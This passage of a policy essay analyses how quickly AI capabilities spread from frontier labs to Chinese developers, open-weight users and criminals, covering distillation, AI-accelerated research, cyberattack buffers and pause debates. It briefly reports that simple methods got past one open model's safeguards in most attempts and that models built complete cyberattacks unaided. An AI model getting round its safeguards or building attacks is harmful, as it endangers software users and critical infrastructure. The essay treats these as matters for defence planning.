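A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of compute because they can pay for an American model to solve a hard problem once, then use the answer repeatedly in training. The Shanghai researchers said that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

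These documents show that distillation is widespread, but not how much it contributed to the best Chinese models, since most of the published examples involve smaller student models and teacher models that are now old. AsiaOne cites only anonymous sources on that question. A US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources may have an interest in the answer.

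They could also all be right. Better engineering and algorithms may account for most of a Chinese model's improvement over the previous one, but American developers were improving their engineering and algorithms too. To narrow a gap, a follower needs something its rival does not have, and distillation is the best candidate on the list. I expect distillation explains a modest share of Chinese progress, but much more of why the lag is four months rather than a year.

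Blocking distillation may also be harder than the accusations imply. In the DeepSeek example, both the teacher and the student models were Chinese. Once one Chinese developer publishes a strong model, the others can distil it without querying an American one. Tighter control of American models' outputs would slow the leading Chinese developer, but would affect the rest only indirectly.

### When AI does the research

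Each of these routes assumes that people find the new ideas. Ho's "wildcard" is that the leaders can run more copies of better models to speed up their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute difference stays fixed. In April 2026 he thought the effect was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing".

Seven months later, the evaluator METR published the most detailed evidence so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on its version of Epoch AI's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95%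 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was "around twice" the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It can't show all of its reasons because, it says, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could learn something useful even from a description of how its research is going.

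When METR included models from all developers, it found that progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that reading harder to defend.

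OpenAI reports something similar with more reservations. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The company expected overall progress to speed up less than its measures of researchers' activity, because research has many other bottlenecks. A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents could complete, unaided, 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those involving writing code to run finished models.

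Open-ended work is harder still. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found that agents struggled to do research without a well-defined task. Its authors call the finding tentative and plan to use a larger sample and newer models. They acknowledge being known for doubting rapid self-improvement, and they recruited collaborators who did not all share their views. The result is compatible with METR's, which concerns the progress people and AI make together on well-specified tasks.

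### Why a doubling implies a much larger speed-up for researchers

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she works out how much help researchers must be getting if capabilities are improving twice as fast.

1. Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows no faster than before, the methods have to supply all of the acceleration. With compute tripling each year and methods improving fourfold, as above, the methods would have to improve about 2.8 times as fast to double the total. Cotra estimates 2 to 3 times.

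2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments. Suppose both matter equally and the compute for experiments hasn't sped up. The gain in researchers' work must then be the square of the gain in methods, which is 4 to 9 times.

3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so the gain has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the current figure at perhaps 10 times.

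Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else, which is far more useful than having ten times as many colleagues. Each step of her estimate relies on a simple model, and she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

If she is roughly right, followers will find this advantage harder to copy than a new algorithm, because they would need both the models that do the work and enough chips to run them. OpenAI reports that in October its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and TechRadar puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000. By comparison, a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns about $400–800 per working day. List prices overstate OpenAI's computing costs, but a company with a tenth of the compute still could not give its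 staff the same help.

It could give them some, though. Chinese researchers can use open-weight models that are a few months old, or pay for American ones when they can get access. They can also copy the methods that the leaders' AI finds, unless the leaders keep them secret. Earlier accelerations spread this way. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability, found strong evidence of acceleration in three, and attributed it to reasoning models. Reasoning models were an American invention, and followers reproduced them within months.

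### The same lag, a larger gap

Suppose the leader gains 2 points a month on some scale and a follower trails by four months, so the gap is 8 points. These are close to Epoch AI's averages for early 2026. The leader then doubles its speed to 4 points a month. After a year, the result depends on how the follower responds:

| What the follower does | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles its speed at the same moment | 8 points | 2 months |
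| Doubles its speed four months later | 16 points | 4 months |
| Keeps its old speed | 32 points | 8 months |

The middle row is the easiest to misread because the lag stays the same while the capability gap doubles. A 16-point gap on Epoch AI's index is about twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If both sides sped up equally, the lag would halve.

In the last row, the follower never speeds up, yet its lag stays at exactly four months for the first four months, while the gap doubles.

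The result depends on how a follower makes progress, as it does for pauses. The two followers from the opening section are each 6 points behind a leader that gains 1 point a month. If the leader's speed doubles, Follower A, which relies on its own research, still gains 1 point a month, so it falls another point behind every month, without limit. Follower B gets most of its progress from the leader and now has more to borrow. If it keeps closing the same share of the gap each month, the gap settles at 13.5 points and the lag at 6.75 months.

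B's gap more than doubles while its lag grows by three weeks. A follower that would stall if the leader stopped would also advance faster if the leader sped up. This depends on continued access to the leader's models. If developers use their best models internally for longer before selling them, B has less to learn from and falls further behind.

Public models show little sign of this widening so far. The best closed and open models have stayed about 8 points apart or less through most of 2026, and the lag has not clearly grown. Followers may have sped up too, or the acceleration at Anthropic may be less typical of the whole frontier, as METR's lower figure of 1.4 suggests. Or the gap may have widened between internal models.

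### Could followers converge instead?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink even if they keep outspending everyone. Their "meek" models are those trained on a small, fixed budget. The argument rests on a scaling law, a formula for how training compute affects a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

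loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

*C* is effective compute, which counts better methods as extra compute. As *C* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, so each further increase has less effect.

They assume that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold, and that everyone benefits from both. A developer that spends $1,000 every year sees its effective compute grow about fourfold annually. The leader starts with the same budget but raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold. The difference in loss between them grows for a little over three years, then shrinks because the leader has less and less left to gain. On these figures, it falls to 44% of its peak after ten years and 6% after twenty. With an older scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years.

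In this model, the calendar lag grows even as the gap in loss shrinks. The developer with the fixed budget falls almost six months further behind the leader every year, and after ten years it is nearly five years behind.

Gundlach and colleagues found some support in real data. On a general knowledge test, the best models sold at a fixed low price had been catching up with the best models overall. When they compared models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. They conclude that limits on compute alone may not keep frontier capabilities from becoming common, and describe a "governance window" in which only a few organisations have the strongest models and rules can target those organisations.

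In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) makes the stronger claim that large-scale training no longer gives any lasting advantage. Grogan relies heavily on DeepSeek-R1's reported training cost of under $6 million, but Ho considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated. Grogan also argues that returns were already flattening between GPT-3 and GPT-4, whose scores on a broad knowledge test rose from about 70% to 86.4%, a smaller gain than GPT-3 had brought. But that rise cut wrong answers by more than half.

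Whether progress looks slow therefore depends on the scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), published a year later by the same research group, is the main qualification of the "meek models" argument. It proves that if a measure has a ceiling, as a test scored from 0 to 100% does, the gap between leader and follower on it must eventually close, even when the leader's compute grows exponentially faster. On a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely or pull further away.

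Two models can converge on one measure but not on another. Suppose the leader's model makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000 and the follower's in two. On a test of single steps, they score 99.9% and 99.8%, so they look nearly equal. On a project of 1,000 steps that any mistake would ruin, the leader succeeds 37% of the time and the follower 14%. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate, as the follower would have to do to match the leader, takes about 90 times as much training compute.

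They give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's work every few hours and only wants it to be right, so once models can work reliably for that long, a better one is hardly worth paying for. The other wants to hand over ever longer projects and always benefits from the best model. A company that uses AI to improve its next AI seems closer to the second engineer, so there is reason to expect the leaders' advantage in research to outlast their advantage on benchmarks.

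Gundlach and colleagues name other conditions in which their argument might fail. They assume that models imitate a fixed body of human text, and are unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data. It might also fail in direct competition, such as a game or possibly a cyberattack, where a tiny difference in skill can decide who wins.

They also assume that everyone benefits equally from better methods, which AI-run research could make false. Followers would then still catch up on measures with a ceiling, but later. If the logarithm of the leader's effective compute grew twice as fast in their formula, the gap would peak nearly twice as high and about a year sooner, but after ten years it would be only 16% larger than in the original case. Faster research at the leaders matters most in the first few years, when supporters of chip controls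 and pauses want to use the lead.

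## Small actors and defenders: when a capability becomes cheap enough to matter

The lag between laboratories is how long a rival developer takes to build a similar model. A criminal group or a small firm doesn't build models, so it needs one that somebody else has published, computing it can afford and the skill to use both. It may therefore gain a capability on the same day as the second laboratory or long afterwards.

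### What it takes to run a strong model

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that someone with a single top-of-the-range gaming card, which cost under $2,500, would be 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over seven on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 on a ranking based on users' preferences. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models of any size were about three months behind that autumn, so the one-card limit seems to add several months.

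Memory is the main constraint. Epoch AI assumed that users compress a model to about 0.54 bytes per parameter, which lets a 32-gigabyte card hold a short text and a model of up to 40 billion parameters. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, and keeping that much text in memory would reduce the limit to about 25 billion parameters. An agent that works for hours needs even more memory. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. For long tasks such as a cyberattack, the lag on a gaming card is probably longer than 6 to 12 months.

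The strongest open-weight models are much too big for one card. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Epoch AI's rule gives these minimum requirements:

| Model | Memory for the parameters | 32-gigabyte gaming cards | Price of the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model for one card (40 billion parameters) | 22 gigabytes | 1 | $2,500 |
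| GLM-5.3 | 173 gigabytes | 6 | $15,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,512 gigabytes | 48 | $120,000 |

Forty-eight gaming cards would run K3 badly, if at all, because they exchange data slowly. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) puts the price of one H100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, at $25,000 or more, and 64 chips at that price would cost $1.6 million. GLM-5.3 is more worrying than K3 for anyone concerned about small groups, because many businesses and criminals can afford $15,000.

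Epoch AI had not updated its gaming-card estimate by late November 2026. The nearest thing to an update is *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), in which a practitioner forecasts that one such card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If Osman is right, the gaming card will be about two years behind the frontier, at least twice the lag Epoch AI found in 2025. One forecast can't establish that the lag has grown, but a longer lag would make sense if the best models' ability now depends more on their size.

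Most people don't need to own the hardware, because they can rent it or pay a company that hosts the model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the American models it rivalled. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build a working attack on Firefox for about $1,000 per version, although the whole project cost over $100,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. If the same is true of cyberattacks, an attack that costs $1,000 today will cost $100–200 in a year.

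If criminals run a model themselves, no hosting company can notice the abuse and close their account. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this makes privately run open-weight models more important to organised crime than frontier models. Criminal groups already trade stolen access, tools and payment services with one another. Saxe thinks no single task holds most of them back, so they would gain most from an assistant that helps with many tasks.

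The cost of skill is harder to estimate. Someone setting up a reliable private system has to choose hardware, compress the model and configure the software that runs it. A small firm may find that harder than paying for the graphics card. A criminal group can hire someone who knows how, which a lone amateur often can't do. These three therefore gain the capability at different times, even though they can all download the same file on the same day.

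### Why staying ahead does not remove the danger

A country leads in AI when its models are more capable than its rivals' models, but misuse depends on whether a model is good enough to do a particular kind of harm.

Suppose a model needs a score of 150 on some index before it can help an amateur shut down a hospital's network. The leading developer's model reaches 150 in January, an open-weight model reaches it in May, and a model that runs on a gaming card reaches it the following January. By then the leader has reached 175 and its lead may be larger than ever, but an amateur with a gaming card can now run a model capable of helping with the attack.

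In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls these two kinds of goal "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets". Governments can pursue frontier targets by watching a few very large computing clusters. A fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so restricting it means watching more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could guard the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

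By this reasoning, chip controls might keep a country from building a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from setting up eight in a basement. An argument for chip controls that begins with American leadership and ends with terrorists has shifted from restricting countries to restricting small groups.

A lead can still help with defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the richest developers could use their better models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Toner thinks this will work in some cases. But a better model protects a system only if someone uses it for that purpose, so the hospital in the example would still need someone to repair its software with the model.

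### The case for resilience

If a dangerous capability will spread anyway, society can use the adaptation buffer to prepare for it. For cyberattacks, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide availability, for example by keeping the most capable models private for some months. Researchers can also forecast a capability before it arrives, which starts the buffer earlier. She therefore supports some restrictions, and notes that many people who call for "nonproliferation" want, when pressed, a delay of only a year or two. She objects to trying to block a capability's spread indefinitely, which she thinks would be ineffective and a threat to freedom.

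*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that governments should put more effort into adaptation, alongside attempts to change what AI systems can do. It defines resilience as a society's capacity to adapt.

The best-known supporters of resilience are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay for Columbia University's Knight Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet. Like Ding, they expect people to adopt AI slowly, especially in fields where mistakes are dangerous. In those fields, use can lag decades behind invention.

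They expect AI to affect jobs gradually because adoption is slow, but they don't rely on slow adoption to protect against misuse. In a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They also accept that followers can match frontier capabilities within months. These two points explain why they want so much spending on defence, which critics miss when they quote only the claim about slow adoption.

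Thompson argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such limits tend to grow. To keep a capability from the public, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. This defence would also depend on a single barrier, so one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it. Resilience relies instead on many separate defences, which protect people wherever an attack comes from.

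Kapoor and Narayanan also point to how people dealt with earlier hacking tools. Automated programs have for years been better than humans at finding certain software flaws, and anyone could download them. Software makers ran the same programs on their own products, with better access to the code than attackers had, and the programs became part of ordinary defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was rougher, and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

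The comparison supports open access to defensive tools, but it is less reassuring about Mythos-class models. The older programs mostly found flaws and left a skilled person to turn them into an attack. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help. Simple methods also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of attempts, but failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, but their account of GLM-5.3's abilities is consistent with Epoch AI's.

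In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study these problems (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and AI's effects to unfold at the pace of human and organisational change. They write that resilience is the most neglected defence and "must become central".

Slow adoption is a problem for this plan because defenders have to adopt AI too. If organisations take years to put AI defences in place while attackers take days to use the same models, attackers gain the advantage. Resilience then becomes more necessary but harder to achieve in time.

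Kapoor and Narayanan recognise part of the difficulty. Resilience needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the US government is bad at all of this, whereas restricting an AI company takes only an order from the executive branch. They would rather improve ordinary government. That would be worthwhile for other reasons too, but it seems unlikely to happen in the few months of delay they expect from restrictions.

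### Can defenders fix software in time?

The best evidence for optimism comes from Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release after using an early version of Mythos Preview. Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Mozilla had early access to the model, capable engineers and a way to send users updates automatically. Even so, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the organization normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, partly to protect people who are slow to update.

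Most organisations are much slower. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises an annual study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon, which found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fix a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. They had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be used by attackers, down from 38%. The median presumably excludes flaws they hadn't finished fixing. All these data predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery of flaws.

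One cause is that defenders have more to fix. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* notes that the median organisation in Verizon's study faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier, and that some programmes for reporting bugs have closed because they could not keep up. Abbasi (2026), whose company Qualys supplied over a billion repair records for the study, describes defenders in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* as "running harder than ever, and still falling behind".

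Finding flaws faster lengthens the backlog of repairs. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, report and repair them. By 22 May 2026, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, who had confirmed repairs for 97. About five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 confirmed repairs, or 0.8% of all findings.

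The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the low number of repairs "weird" and criticised Anthropic for not releasing more details. VulnCheck's count must leave out many repairs, since Firefox alone had fixed 271 flaws by April. The count also excludes repairs that maintainers made but did not confirm. The low number is still a bad sign for volunteer-run projects, which have fewer people than Mozilla to check reports.

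### A seven-month buffer

At the longer of AISI's two estimates for cyber capabilities, the buffer is seven months, or 210 days. Defenders have to find a flaw, check it, write a fix and get people to install it. The table assumes 45 days to find a flaw and 90 to check and repair it, except for a fast browser maker, which needs 30 days for each. For most organisations, it uses Verizon's median of 43 days to install the fix.

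| Situation | Find | Check and repair | Install | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser with early access to the model and weekly updates | 30 | 30 | 7 | 67 days | 143 days to spare |
| Ordinary business software, maker has early access | 45 | 90 | 43 | 178 days | 32 days to spare |
| The same software, maker waits for the public release | 63 + 45 | 90 | 43 | 241 days | 31 days late |
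| Hospital device that engineers update once a year | 45 | 90 | up to 365 | up to 500 days | up to 290 days late |

The 63 days in the third row run from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the public release of Fable 5. That is long enough to turn a small success into a failure, so it matters who gets the model first. Z.ai uses this point in its own favour. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August that the company wanted smaller security teams and open-source developers to have advanced tools, rather than leave them under the control of a few closed companies. Publishing a model gives those defenders access but also ends the buffer.

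The buffer may also be shorter than seven months. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived, about five months after its announcement. With a 150-day buffer, the ordinary business in the second row would be 28 days late.

The table treats each flaw separately, but maintainers have to work through a queue. A seven-month buffer leaves about four months for repairs, after 45 days for discovery and 43 for installation. Maintainers would have had to repair about 400 flaws a month to fix the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported by May within those four months. Between May and September they confirmed about 30 repairs a month. Even if the true number was several times higher, most of the repairs would have come too late.

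Installing fixes may be the hardest part to speed up. Ament and colleagues note that Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, and think even that may be too slow. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a security specialist who expects cheap open-weight models to do the most damage to industrial systems, cameras and building controls, which owners rarely patch and sometimes don't know they have. In a September essay urging the industry to use its remaining time, the developer jyn also calls deploying fixes the hard part.

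The buffer helps only if maintainers of vulnerable software get access to a strong model early on, they have enough staff to fix the flaws it finds, and users install the fixes before attackers catch up. Even then, if the next model finds just as many flaws, defenders will have to start over with a new buffer. Holley thinks defenders can get ahead, which would require removing old flaws faster than new code adds them.

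Defenders can make some preparations without knowing the flaw. A hospital that learns to install updates in a week will be quicker with every later fix, and one that disconnects old equipment from the internet may not need the fix at all. This work can begin before the dangerous model exists, so it is useful even if the lag shrinks to a few weeks.

### Harms that no patch can fix

Biology is a harder case because nobody can update people's immune systems the way software companies can patch millions of computers overnight. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so strongly that having better models would not be enough to defend against them. Amodei fears that protection against engineered viruses would take years, which counts against the resilience position as well as open weights. If he is right, a buffer of seven months or even two years would end before the main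 defence was ready.

The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* adds that governments can't rely on an approach modelled on nuclear inspections when people can run capable models privately.

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that attackers need more than information. Someone planning a biological attack also needs materials, equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can already screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in the checks. These measures work whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

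This is a good answer as long as the physical steps remain difficult. During a short buffer, suppliers could start screening more orders and governments could stockpile protective equipment, but the universal flu vaccine that Toner also lists would take much longer. Screening lowers the chance of an attack but does little to limit the harm once a virus is spreading. People who think a single failure could kill millions may reasonably still want to keep the most capable biological models private, even for a few extra months.

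Toner thought in April 2025 that this buffer had already begun. OpenAI had just reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. She thought this forecast was clear enough for work on defences to begin. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan still described the US government's resilience efforts as "underwhelming".

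## Published arguments that assume incompatible speeds

Two claims about how fast AI capabilities spread can seem to conflict for three reasons.

- They contradict each other, because no single set of facts could make both true.
- They assume different policies. China could be four months behind under leaky chip controls and a year behind under strict ones.
- They are about different actors or capabilities. China could be close behind in models but far behind in making chips.

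Answering the five questions from the opening section (which actor, which capability, from what date, by what route and under what policy) usually shows which reason applies. It also matters who is speaking, because critics often combine remarks by two people who support the same policy and call them contradictory, when each person is consistent.

### Do Chinese developers copy too much to exploit a pause?

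Three of Anthropic's positions look hard to reconcile. In February 2026 it gave up its promise to pause alone, because competitors would carry on. Its May paper says that Chinese developers have stayed close "by exploiting loopholes in US export control policies" and through distillation (Anthropic). In June it expected many other companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. But if followers get most of their progress from the leader, a leader that stops should stay ahead for longer than the current lag suggests.

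*America First*, a newsletter essay written after the release of Kimi K3, describes the same tension in the wider debate. People want a treaty because China might otherwise overtake the United States, and some of them also say that Chinese developers copy American models. The essay suggests that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American progress might slow everyone, even without a treaty.

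Anthropic's claims don't conflict when it is the only company pausing, because they are about different competitors. OpenAI announced a model close to Mythos Preview after 80 days. If Anthropic alone paused, Chinese developers would still have a leader to copy, since they could distil OpenAI's models.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he believes AI can be built safely, but "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That sounds like the promise Anthropic had dropped, but the two statements are consistent if they cover different situations. A careful developer that lacks one safeguard might still do more good by staying in the race, whereas staying in does no good if nobody can build AI safely, however fast competitors move.

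Amodei rejects a pause by all American developers partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Yet in July he argued that China can't build models more powerful than American ones without American chips, according to a summary by baeke.info (2026). The two views are compatible if the July claim assumes that American developers keep advancing. A country with too few chips to overtake a leader that keeps advancing may still overtake one that pauses, because reaching any fixed level of capability takes less computing power over time.

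How soon that would happen depends on what Chinese developers get from the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, say that people planning a slowdown should ask, "What would the US-China gap look like if we slowed down?" They separate the capabilities China develops itself from those it derives from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and help from American models.

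Anthropic's two explanations for why China is close behind, distillation and smuggled chips, imply different catch-up speeds during a pause. A follower that mostly distils would run out of new models to copy, so it might need eight months to make up a four-month lag. A follower that does its own research on smuggled chips could keep using them and might need about four.

Anthropic seems to have the second follower in mind at least as much as the first. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) said that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". If so, fear of a long national pause is consistent with the rest of Anthropic's position. But Amodei also hopes to gain a year or two by slowing down without losing the American lead, which works only if Chinese developers borrow a great deal. If he assumes heavy borrowing when he defends a slowdown, he should also assume it when he considers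 a short pause. His other objections, such as the loss of AI's benefits, don't depend on China's speed.

The May paper calls chip controls "incredibly successful" and also says that they "have not gone far enough". Both claims could be true, because China might have caught up without controls and might have fallen further behind with stricter ones. Nobody can observe either alternative.

### Countries and projects

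Anthropic also has to explain why Chinese models are close when the United States has several times as much compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* offers an explanation that the May paper doesn't use: American compute is split among many companies. AI Futures Project estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10%, and China about 15%. If China put two-thirds of its share into a single project, that project would have at least as much compute as OpenAI, even though the United States as a whole would still have five times as much as China.

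Compute could then determine which project leads, while each country's total would predict little. This supports Anthropic's premise but weakens its forecast of a 12–24 month lead. If stricter controls cut China's share of compute to about 7%, the American advantage would rise to elevenfold. If China still gave two-thirds of its compute to one project, Google would have a little over three times as much as that project. By the formula in the section on chip controls, that is a lead of about 6–10 months.

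China doesn't seem to have concentrated its chips this way by July 2026, since Moonshot, which had the best Chinese model, was short of computing capacity. But Beijing could do so in response to tighter controls.

### Why seek a treaty if China is behind?

The AI Futures Project's published plan is consistent about how fast capabilities spread, although critics can accuse supporters of a pause of claiming both that China is too far behind to exploit one and that capabilities spread too quickly to do without a treaty. The project thinks China would need about a year to catch up, and Lifland wants a slowdown of many years. The United States could therefore start the slowdown alone, but without a treaty China would catch up long before it ended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty would have both countries stop together, so it doesn't depend on China being behind.

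*America First* has a more serious problem, because its plan can't fully protect the American lead and also let safety research catch up, which the essay gives as the purpose of a slowdown. It suggests that American companies could coordinate to release new capabilities more slowly while continuing much of their internal progress. That might keep the American lead by giving Chinese developers less to copy. But safety researchers would have to catch up with the internal models too, since unreleased models can also do harm, as OpenAI's July accident showed. If the companies slowed their internal work as well, they would use up some of their lead.

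The essay describes its case as speculative and its evidence that Chinese progress depends on American progress as mostly "a few interesting tweets". A better measure, according to the essay, would be how much of each foreign release comes from the public capabilities of American models.

China might also choose not to exploit a pause. Chan (2026), the Brookings researcher, told Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This claim is about aims, so it is compatible with any estimate of how fast capabilities spread. The policymakers' aims are weak protection during a long pause, because companies may have different aims and officials can change their minds once a rival has stopped.

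### Is regulation how the race is lost?

In July, David Sacks complained about both requiring approval for models before release and banning new data centres. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Axios. In January he had feared that "1,200 different AI laws in the states" could make the United States lose the race (Fortune (2026)). In June, Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quoted him as saying that it was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts".

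In June, Sacks criticized the idea of "an FDA for AI". The US drug regulator often takes most of a year to review a new drug, and an AI regulator that slow could use up the entire lead he described. A 30-day review would use at most 11–17% of it. His argument is therefore stronger against slow licensing than against short reviews.

In June he put China six to nine months behind, and in July he described K3 as "at or near the frontier". The two statements are consistent because K3 was new evidence, but for the second he cited a front-end coding leaderboard and other benchmarks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* contrasts Moonshot's claim that K3 is comparable to the best American models with the joint American and British assessment, in which K3 did much worse at cyberattacks.

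K3 is also poor evidence that regulating AI makes a country lose the race. Chinese developers had narrowed the gap while the United States had almost no binding federal rules on frontier models. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days and ended about two weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Sacks could answer that he was warning about what new rules would do to an already close race. That worry is reasonable, but K3 is evidence only that the race is close.

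Sacks's statement to Axios doesn't say what he wants to export or to whom, so it doesn't show that his praise for a "pro-export" policy conflicts with his view that every month counts. The two could conflict if the exports include chips for China.

He described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon". If China was six to nine months behind, as he said, it would have an equivalent between October 2026 and January 2027. That leaves little time to repair vulnerable software, and removing American rules would not provide more.

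### Close in models, dependent on chips

Jensen Huang wrote in November 2025 that "China is nanoseconds behind America in AI", according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. He also argues that selling chips to China would keep its researchers building on American technology. Together, these claims seem to imply that China has caught up but still depends on American technology.

"Nanoseconds" was an exaggeration, since Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average and never by less than four. In January 2026, officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up (Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026)).

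Even so, Huang's two claims are compatible, because one is about models and the other is about chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei relies on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Smuggling in ten times China's entire usable supply of that memory in 2028 would raise the figure only to about 11%. Chinese models can be close to the frontier partly because their developers still use American chips.

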